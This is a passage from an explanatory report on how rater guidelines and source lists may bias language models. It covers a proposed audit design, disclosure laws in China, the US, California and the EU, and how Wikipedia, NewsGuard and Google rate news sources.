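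Different definitions can give very different results. A newer OpenAI model overwhelmingly named Democrats when Convovo's election study forced it to name candidates. That does not contradict OpenAI's findings, because answering a user who demands a choice is different from volunteering an opinion.

Neither company's test showed the model the same text with different outlets named beside it. A model could pass both tests and still consistently treat left-leaning newspapers as more trustworthy than right-leaning ones, as most models in the AllSides experiment did.

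### An audit of one banned outlet

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a Claude model is biased against Reuters, which was on Surge AI's banned list. The Associated Press is a good control because it is also a long-established news agency and was on neither of Surge's lists. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Yang and Menczer tested a Claude model.

The auditor first collects many news events and has two short articles written about each, matched for length, facts and quality. The model reads both articles, one under each agency's name, and chooses the one it would rely on. For every event there are four possible arrangements:

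| Arrangement | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text 1, Reuters | Text 2, AP |
| 2 | Text 2, AP | Text 1, Reuters |
| 3 | Text 1, AP | Text 2, Reuters |
| 4 | Text 2, Reuters | Text 1, AP |

A model that always picks the first article would choose Reuters in arrangements 1 and 4, and one that always prefers Text 1 would choose it in arrangements 1 and 2. In both cases Reuters is chosen exactly half the time, so neither habit can be mistaken for a source preference. The simplest approach is to pick one arrangement at random for each event and record one choice.

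The number of events depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the model would choose the AP 55% of the time. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 50%. The required number is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success, and 0.05 is the difference between the two rates. Larger differences take far fewer events to detect. A preference as strong as some in the tests by Khan and colleagues, where an outlet might win 70% or 80% of its comparisons, would show up in well under a hundred comparisons.

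The 780 pairs must be independent. If the auditor wrote only 25 pairs of articles and used each about 31 times, quirks in those articles would affect many results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for groups of raters that also applies here. The auditor divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each pair appears and ρ is the correlation between results from the same pair. With m = 31.2 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is about 4, so 780 results are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. The chance of detecting the 55% rate then falls from 80% to below 30%. Showing every event in all four arrangements is still worthwhile, but the auditor should average the four choices and count them as one observation.

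Testing many outlets also produces false positives. If an auditor tested all 55 banned entries and none had any effect, two or three would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. Dividing that threshold by 55 solves this but raises the number of pairs needed for each entry to about 1,700.

### Why a positive result does not identify the guideline

If the model chooses the AP 55% of the time, the auditor has found a source preference, but Surge's list is only one possible cause. The AP may simply have a better reputation in the pretraining text. To check this, the auditor could run the same test on another company's model. If that model also chose the AP 55% of the time, a list used only for Claude would be an unlikely explanation. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes about 1,560 pairs per model, twice as many as testing one model against 50%.

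Even a preference found only in Claude might have other causes. If Surge's list reflected websites' decisions to opt out of AI training, Reuters could have been missing from both the raters' work and Anthropic's pretraining text. Claude might then have been trained on less text from Reuters than from the AP. The control outlet doesn't help separate these two explanations, because the agencies differ in both respects. An AI grader that scored some outlets higher than others, or a system prompt about reliable sources, could also produce the preference.

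A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the auditor may learn. Say the auditor begins with a 20% belief that the list created a preference against Reuters. If it did, the test has an 80% chance of a positive result. If it did not, the other causes still give a 60% chance of one. After a positive result, the probability that the list is responsible is:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 25%

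More test questions would barely change this figure, because the auditor already knows that the preference exists. A more helpful test would be unlikely to come out positive when the preference has another cause. If it did so in only 10% of those cases, the same calculation would give 67%.

An auditor with access to earlier versions of the model could run such a test. They could audit the base model, then repeat the audit after training on demonstrations and again after training on preference labels. A preference already present in the base model could not have come from raters, while one that first appeared after the demonstrations might have, though the auditor would still need to know what else changed at that stage. Researchers can practise this on Tulu 3, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, but companies seldom release the intermediate versions of their best models.

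The auditor would also need the raters' records, including the list in force on each date, the results of the live website check, and the demonstrations and labels that each rater produced. These would show whether raters stopped citing Reuters when the ban began, and whether they started to prefer other answers over those that cited it. Such changes would establish that the list affected the raters' work. As with Grok's tutors, showing that this work changed the model would require the company to retrain it without the affected examples and then repeat the audit. A legally required audit could in principle include this step, but retraining a large model is expensive, and a company might offer a smaller one instead.

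A negative result would need the same caution. If raters were not allowed to cite Reuters, the model might have learned to search elsewhere for breaking news without learning to distrust an article that carries the agency's name. The auditor should therefore also ask open questions about recent events, with web search on, and count how often the model cites each agency when both have covered the story.

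## Laws that dictate or disclose training instructions

An auditor who can read the raters' instructions does not have to infer them from a model's citations. China, the US federal government, California and the European Union now require some information about how companies train their models, but only China specifies what rater guidelines must contain. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to a contractor's source list like the one leaked from Surge AI.

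| Rules | Who must comply | What they cover | Would they have exposed the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Public AI services that can influence opinion | Sources, rater guidelines, training of raters, review of labels | Probably, but only to regulators |
| US federal purchasing | Companies that sell language models to agencies | Usage policies and model summaries, with more detail if an agency asks | Only to an agency that asked the right question |
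| California | Developers whose AI systems are open to Californians | A public summary of training datasets | No |
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation for regulators and a public summary | Perhaps to regulators |

### China's rules for sources and raters

The binding text in China is the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content such as incitement to subvert state power and "false and harmful information". Under the Measures, developers must also write clear, specific and workable rater guidelines, train their raters, and explain the guidelines to regulators during an inspection.

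The details are in technical standards. A government committee on cybersecurity published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Two national standards took effect on November 1, 2025. One, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), builds on TC260-003 and covers a service from training data to complaint handling. The other, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers only raters' work.

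Under the broader standard, a developer must check a random sample of a source before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. The developer must repeat the check after collection and discard any source that fails. An October 2023 draft called for blacklisting such sources, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

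A source can be a whole web domain. The prohibited content falls into 29 categories, from defamation to "harming the national image". If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles fell into these categories, a Chinese developer would have to exclude the whole newspaper, including its medical reporting. The standard does not specify a sample size. A developer that read 100 of this newspaper's articles would have about a 44% chance of finding five or fewer prohibited ones and keeping the source. If it read 1,000, that chance would fall to about 10%.

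The standard also bars developers from collecting pages whose owners forbid it through robots.txt, which may explain many of Surge's bans. A Chinese blacklist could therefore mix political exclusions with legal ones. These rules apply to text that goes directly into training. They do not expressly stop a rater from reading a banned newspaper before writing an answer, though the answer must contain nothing prohibited.

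Rater guidelines must set out the objectives, data formats, methods and quality measures. Developers need one set of guidelines for ordinary tasks and another for safety. The first should lead raters to write accurate and objective answers, and the State Administration for Market Regulation requires it to include good and bad examples. The second must show raters how to answer risky prompts in a way that steers the user in a positive direction. In a note on an earlier draft, CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* points out that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

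Raters study the relevant laws and the guidelines, and must pass a test before they may work. They must retrain and retest when the guidelines change significantly. One person writes or labels an answer, another reviews it, an arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor checks samples of everyone's work. In Coyne's terms, this is extension, because raters apply the designers' judgment and the state is one of the designers.

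The annotation standard includes several sample answers. When a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, the good answer describes its history and sights, while the bad one recommends going to Nanjing instead. When a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, the good answer explains that this is physically impossible, while the bad one gives design steps. The standard classifies this bad answer as a serious departure from scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. Scientific common sense and mainstream understanding agree about perpetual motion, but mainstream understanding of a disputed event in Chinese history depends partly on what the state has allowed people to publish. None of the sample answers shows raters how to judge answers about such events.

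### How China reviews labels and guidelines

At least one reviewer must approve each safety label, and if more than 5% of a batch fails the safety check, the developer must discard the batch. For ordinary labels, reviewers check a sample from each batch. If they find inaccurate content, raters redo the work, but if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the whole batch is void. A manager therefore loses much more from one politically unacceptable answer than from one wrong date. Raters who know this have a reason to avoid sensitive facts even when the guidelines allow them.

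The State Administration for Market Regulation recommends that at least 3% of all labels concern safety, with at least 200 for each main risk. A draft had put the share at 30%, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The broader standard lists 31 risks, so 200 labels for each would come to 6,200. That is more than 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 labels, so small developers would have to devote a larger share of their labels to safety than large ones.

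Developers must also record each correction, including the names of the original rater and the person who made the change, both versions of the label, and the time of each. An auditor would need these records, among others, to find out whether a new guideline changed raters' choices. A third standard requires developers to attach source information and web addresses to pretraining and fine-tuning data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

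Chinese regulators receive rater guidelines when AI models are registered. The *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou government guide to registration, lists the guidelines among the key documents, along with blocked keywords and test questions. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so Chinese regulators may hold the largest collection of rater guidelines anywhere. The public gets a list of approved services and their filing numbers.

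If a contractor like Surge had worked for one of these services, its list of permitted sites would probably have counted as part of the labelling method, and regulators could have read it. But the standards do not specifically require such a list, so a company could file guidelines that met every listed requirement without including it.

The standards are officially recommendations. Bit Wise expected the broader one to become binding in practice, because developers need approval to launch. Developers run the required tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought some could hide non-compliant data. But regulators also test each model before launch, and provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. CSET doubts China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

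### What the rules do to Chinese models' answers

A Chinese model must answer some political questions to pass. It must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer, which cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". In a separate test, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers therefore have to train the model to give acceptable answers about these subjects, which is more likely to change its beliefs than training it to refuse.

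The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused only a few percent. When the Chinese models answered, their responses tended to be shorter and contain more mistakes. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center has an interest in this result because it works for a government that is competing with China, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

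None of this evidence isolates the effect of the raters. Chinese models learn partly from a censored internet, so some of the difference could come from pretraining. Pan and Xu found that the gap remained when they asked in English, where the available text is less censored, which suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation. Services also filter answers after the model has written them. A reader of Bit Wise's explainer described DeepSeek starting to answer a sensitive question and then deleting the whole answer, which suggests filtering because a model trained to refuse would probably not have started.

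Developers use the same list of risks to filter pretraining text, write safety guidelines and block keywords, so any of these could explain a refusal. Comparing models from before and after November 2025 would not help much, because TC260-003 had already set out similar rules in February 2024. A better test is to compare the base model with the version trained for chat, as in the proposed audit of Claude. If the weights are public, researchers can run both versions without the company's filters. Any difference between the two could still come from AI-written data or automatic graders rather than raters.

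### Conditions on US federal purchases

President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

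The rule covers only what developers do "intentionally", so it excludes many of the effects described so far. The reward models that leaned left after training on truthfulness labels would not break it, because nobody designed them to lean. The rule also exempts judgments that users can readily see, so a developer can keep a political instruction if it discloses the instruction.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma, and it counts the concept of systemic racism as part of DEI. xAI made an intentional judgment about a political subject when it ruled that Grok was wrong to bring up systemic racism, but an official who followed the order's examples might well regard that ruling as neutral.

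Agencies apply the principles under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance that the White House budget office issued on December 11, 2025. They must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or the data, which often describes training and test results
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles

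An agency that wants more information can ask about actions in pretraining or post-training that affect "the factuality and grounding of LLM outputs". It can request system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States and in which country. The answer could reveal where a company's raters work. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

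The four basic items would not have revealed Surge's list. A longer request might have, since a rule about which websites raters may use affects the factual basis of a model's answers. But the vendor would have had to know about the list, and Anthropic said it did not until the leak. OMB warns agencies that a reseller may know little about how the developer built a model, but it does not warn them that a developer may know little about its contractors' instructions.

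Agencies should make the requirements a material condition of the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, proposed a standard contract clause that included the neutrality principle. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, and before extending them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

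The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Until they appear, it is unclear whether companies would have to give auditors their guidelines on political answers or sources, and an auditor hired to check safety controls might never ask for them.

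### California's summaries and xAI's lawsuit

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) counts 12 required topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned or processed them. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and treats retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new version. It sets no penalty, but the state could probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

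The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so raters' demonstrations and labels count as training data. For a dataset with labels, the developer must describe the types of labels but does not have to publish the instructions used to produce them. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists data from human trainers as one of several broad sources. A company whose raters used Surge's list could likewise give the raters as the source of the demonstrations, without naming the websites they had consulted or avoided.

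xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. If the state forces the company to reveal them, xAI says, it takes private property without the compensation that the Constitution requires. Even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. xAI also argues that the law is too vague to follow, and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about how it builds Grok.

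California replies that a general description reveals nothing valuable and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. It compares the summaries to other factual statements about products, which courts let states require more easily than statements of opinion. The state says the information helps people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting this view. The institute, which normally defends free speech against the government, argues that developers currently control what the public can learn about systems that shape public debate.

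On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, so California had to meet a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted. He criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He did not rule that the law is constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but the company had not shown that it was likely to win.

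xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. A summary too general to help a rival is probably also too general to help a user find the source of a bias. A more detailed summary would serve the state's purpose better but would strengthen xAI's claim that it reveals trade secrets. The 12 topics do not specify how much detail is enough.

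A law that required companies to publish rater guidelines would face a harder legal test than AB 2013. AB 2013 covers facts such as the number of items in a dataset, while a rule about how to answer questions on abortion expresses a judgment, much as a newspaper's editorial policy does. Another California law required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Musk's company X challenged it, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it probably violated the First Amendment. A lawyer for a chatbot company could make almost the same argument about guidelines on political neutrality.

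The trade-secret argument would also have to change. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A long rulebook that a company has refined over several years could meet both conditions, even after thousands of raters have read it, if they signed confidentiality agreements. Surge's spreadsheet is a weaker candidate because anyone with the link could open it, and a rival would probably profit little from learning that raters may use the Mayo Clinic as a source.

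A court could allow some disclosure requirements and block others. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### Documentation in the European Union

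Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can see much more than the public can. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the developer obtained and selected its data. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers that don't comply. Officials who receive the documents must protect trade secrets.

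The list for general-purpose models does not mention rater guidelines. The same Act's list for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, does mention labelling procedures. A company could argue that lawmakers left labelling rules out of the first list on purpose. A regulator could answer that nobody can explain what RLHF optimises a model for without describing the instructions behind the labels. The regulator's reading seems to fit the documentation's purpose better, but it would more easily justify a request for a description of the instructions than for their full text.

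The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers is more specific. Its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data, but this part goes to regulators, not the public. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the code. A contractor's source list could count as a method of annotation, so a company that completed the form carefully might mention it. As with the American guidance, the company would have to know the list existed.

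The public receives a summary of the training content, which follows a template from the Commission. It covers large datasets and names the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. Surge's list would not appear there because a rater who reads a page and writes an answer has not scraped the site, and because the summary doesn't list sources the developer banned.

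The summary could still help with the imagined audit of Claude and Reuters. If Reuters appeared among the main scraped domains, an auditor would have less reason to attribute the model's preference to a lack of Reuters text in pretraining. Its absence would show less, because the data could still include text from smaller domains or copies of Reuters articles on other sites.

### Political pressure in the name of neutrality

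An official who checks whether a model is neutral must first decide what a neutral answer is, and officials could disagree about this as easily as xAI's tutors could about the minimum wage. If the official can also end a contract, the developer has a reason to train the model to give the answer that the official prefers, even before any threat. Under the American order, a new administration could keep both principles and change only what counts as dogma, and vendors would have to adjust.

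The pressure can affect people who never use a government chatbot, because developers usually train one model for many customers. A company could limit the effect by giving agencies a different system prompt, and OMB lists customisable system instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. But a prompt does not always override what a model learned in training, as the experiment with swapped outlet names showed.

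The order makes an administration the judge of its own political neutrality. Supporters can fairly reply that the alternative is also political, since private companies already tell raters how to handle abortion, race and immigration, and usually keep the instructions secret. They can add that a government has to specify what it buys, and that no company has to sell to it. Neither point explains why an administration should have this role. The order's exception for disclosed judgments is a better defence. If a vendor could always comply by publishing its instructions, officials would not need to decide whether those instructions were neutral. Under the present guidance, they still have to decide which answers violate the principles.

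California's law and the EU's public summary avoid much of this problem because an official can check whether a developer has described its data without judging the model's output. A government could still use a disclosure to single out a company whose sources it dislikes. The recent federal action over NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, makes this a realistic concern. The risk is greater when only officials see the information. In China, regulators can read a company's guidelines and demand changes, and users have no way to find out. If the public received the same documents at the same time, outsiders could at least see what a company changed after officials complained.

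A government can also influence models without any law about AI. Raters who follow a guideline such as "prefer answers that cite official health bodies" reward answers that match the health agency's current recommendations. If a new administration rewrites the agency's page on vaccines, those raters will begin to reward different answers, even though neither the company nor the contractor has changed its instructions.

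## Source ratings that outsiders can read and dispute

A health agency or newspaper can change after it joins an approved source list, so someone has to keep checking whether it still belongs. Surge AI's spreadsheet gave no reasons for its entries and no way to challenge them. Wikipedia, the ratings company NewsGuard and Google's search division also judge sources, and they publish much more about how they do it.

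| System | Who decides | Criteria | Public record | How an outlet can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's source list | Volunteer editors, by discussion | Record of accuracy and fact-checking | Ratings, reasons and past discussions | Join or start a discussion |
| NewsGuard | Staff journalists and editors | Nine weighted pass-or-fail tests | The criteria, with scores and reasons for subscribers | Reply before publication, report an error or ask for a new review |
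| Google's search raters | Contractors who follow Google's manual | Trust, page quality and usefulness | The manual, but no ratings | No procedure for disputing a rating |

### How Wikipedia's editors rate sources

Wikipedia's volunteers started their perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, in 2018 to keep track of sources they argued about repeatedly. They summarise those discussions in the list and warn that consensus can change. An outlet that nobody has disputed may not appear, so its absence does not imply that it is unreliable.

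Each entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list has a rating, a short explanation, and links to the discussions behind it. The five ratings run from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted", which means that Wikipedia's software blocks links to the site. "Deprecated" is one step milder than "blacklisted". Editors deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats in 2018. Under its entry, they can still cite the site for its own opinions, but not for facts.

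The links make mistakes easier to find. In 2019, editors agreed to deprecate a group of sites associated with Russian disinformation and applied the decision to the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. A year later, someone pointed out that the 2019 discussion had not specifically mentioned 112 Ukraine. Editors held another discussion, and Wikipedia's perennial sources list now gives the broadcaster the milder rating "generally unreliable".

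The *Daily Mail* was the first source that Wikipedia editors deprecated. In January 2017, an editor proposed on a public noticeboard that Wikipedia stop using the newspaper as a source. Supporters cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabricated stories. Opponents replied that the rules already allowed editors to reject a bad article, and that the paper had been more reliable in the past. About a month later, a group of editors closed the discussion and ruled that the *Mail* was generally unreliable. They asked for a filter to warn anyone who tried to cite it, and encouraged volunteers to review the thousands of citations already in articles.

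The *Mail* had no formal right of reply before the decision. Its publisher called the ban politically motivated and said that the *Mail* and its website had published more than half a million stories in a year, while the UK press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. Upheld complaints are a weak measure of accuracy, because the regulator rules only on complaints that people pursue. The ban's supporters collected examples of bad stories, but these don't give an error rate either. Editors reopened the question in late 2018 and kept the ban.

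A source's rating can also depend on the subject. In 2024, Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on most other subjects. Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to intervene, but the foundation leaves such decisions to editors.

### The charge of political slant

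According to Wikipedia's article on the list, some media have called it a "blacklist" biased against conservative outlets. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its main critics, made a similar charge in September 2025 and called for abolishing source blacklists. The next month, Senator Ted Cruz complained to the foundation that editors rated CNN and MSNBC generally reliable, but Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science. House Republicans had already opened an inquiry into organised attempts to manipulate articles.

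Editors reply that they judge a source's record, whatever its politics. Occupy Democrats has a poor rating, while *The Wall Street Journal*, whose editorial page is conservative, has a good one. Neither side's examples settle the question, because conservative sites could fare worse either because editors are biased or because more of those sites publish false claims. A better test would compare outlets with similar error rates to see whether the conservative ones still received lower ratings.

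In Coyne's terms, Wikipedia's editors can supply evidence about a source, but they have little authority to speak for the public because they are self-selected. Wikipedia's perennial sources instructions let any editor update the list after a discussion, but a few persistent people can still dominate the process. On the list's talk page, one editor complained that some entries rested on discussions with only a few participants, or had not been discussed for five or ten years. A developer that copied the ratings without the links to these discussions would lose the information needed to spot the weak entries.

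### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard, founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, pays its own staff to rate news sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists how many points each criterion is worth. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
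| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

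NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that fails only the first two of the nine tests scores exactly 60 and is rated "Credible with Exceptions". An accurate site that hides its owners, editors and writers, doesn't label its advertising and publishes no corrections scores 62.5. The two sites have almost the same score but very different faults, so a developer that wants accurate sources would learn more from the nine separate results than from the total.

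If a site seems likely to fail any criterion, NewsGuard contacts the publisher before publishing the rating. It includes relevant replies in a "Nutrition Label", which gives the reasons and evidence for the score. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, an editor's note records later changes, and publishers can report factual errors or ask for a new review after changing their practices. NewsGuard makes the final decision itself, so publishers have no independent appeal. Outsiders generally have to subscribe to read the scores and labels.

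Reviews have corrected at least one mistake. Nieman Lab quoted NewsGuard's admission that it had made an error and changed a rating.

NewsGuard also licenses its ratings to AI companies. Its *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that lets Microsoft's chatbot use them when it answers from the web. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* offers AI companies ratings of 35,000 sources as human-labelled data, and NewsGuard markets the ratings for fine-tuning. When a score is corrected, a chatbot that looks up ratings during a search can use the new score the same day, but a model fine-tuned on the old score may keep the old source preference until the developer retrains it.

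Conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of bias. InfluenceWatch reports that the Media Research Center, a conservative group, claimed liberal outlets scored 27 points higher on average. NewsGuard replied that it gave the center's own website a high score. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than the liberal *Daily Beast*. Like a count of Wikipedia's bans, the average gap doesn't allow for differences in accuracy. NewsGuard chose its examples, and they could be true even if its ratings were biased on average.

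### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May 2025, the FTC demanded documents about NewsGuard's ratings, methods, finances and customers, going back to its founding. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but objected to the rest.

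The FTC then approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the condition that they restrict their use of ratings. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how the condition changed. The draft condition covered advertising decisions based on a publisher's political views. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, complained that this wording would not apply to NewsGuard. The final version, in September 2025, covered judgments about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics."

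NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. The company said its legal costs had approached 30% of the revenue from its services for advertisers, and that a long-standing client had left after the merger order. It cited as evidence of motive FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's remark that audits and investigations are expensive, so a company's easiest course is to obey the regulator.

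Ferguson gave the FTC's side in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The agency was investigating whether advertising agencies had agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers. It had sent similar demands to advertising agencies, trade associations and other groups, and 17 of those demands were still outstanding. Ferguson argued that these other demands showed the FTC had not singled out NewsGuard for its speech, and that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation.

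In April 2026, the FTC announced settlements with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It alleged that the large agencies had agreed on a common standard that cut off sites carrying "misinformation". It also alleged that firms such as NewsGuard had used that label against disfavoured political views. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies. These settlements do not establish that NewsGuard's ratings were biased or that it took part in a boycott.

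The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's documents on April 16, saying the April settlements had made it unnecessary. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, agencies can still use such standards to direct advertising if an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard considers the orders a broader form of the same retaliation. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but it can ask again.

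NewsGuard appealed, and on October 6 the judges questioned its lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The FTC has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from agreeing to boycott publishers, but it could have banned those agreements without restricting how each agency uses judgments about accuracy. The change in wording after Newsmax's complaint also supports NewsGuard's claim that the FTC was targeting its ratings. In a similar case in August 2025, a court called an FTC demand to the watchdog group Media Matters a "straightforward First Amendment violation" and blocked it.

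The FTC's orders apply to advertising agencies, not AI companies. But if several chatbot developers licensed the same ratings and all stopped citing the same outlets, a regulator could try to make a similar case that they had colluded. A developer that had recorded its own reasons for each decision could more easily show that it had acted independently.

### What Google tells its search raters

Google has roughly 16,000 contractors who rate search results, which is a different job from rating its chatbot's answers. They work from its public *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, which run to well over 100 pages. Google asks them to rate a page's quality separately from how well it meets the needs of someone making a particular search. A well-researched history of passports could therefore get a high quality rating and still be a poor result for someone who wants to renew one.

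The manual groups experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust as E-E-A-T, and treats trust as the most important. A trustworthy page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable, but the requirements depend on the type of page. For example, an online shop needs secure payments, and a product review should be honest. An expert's page can still be untrustworthy, since a financial fraudster may know a great deal about investing.

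Google sets stricter standards for subjects that could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. On these subjects, raters should expect accurate information that agrees with well-established expert consensus where one exists. They also research a site's reputation, and should believe credible independent sources over the site's claims about itself. Google suggests in its manual that raters check news articles and Wikipedia, so the opinions of Wikipedia's editors can also affect Google's ratings.

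Google mainly uses the ratings to compare versions of its search system across many searches, though it also uses them as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. A low rating does not directly push a page down the search results. However, Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling in the federal search monopoly case described a Google ranking model trained partly on raters' scores. A rating can therefore affect a site indirectly, much as a preference label affects answers the rater never saw.

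Google publishes the general rules and a log of changes to them, but not the ratings. Outsiders cannot see how often raters disagree, how much their scores count in training, or what extra instructions they receive for particular projects. A newspaper can check whether it meets the published standard, but it cannot find out whether a rater marked it down, so it cannot dispute the rating.

### A source list that gives its reasons

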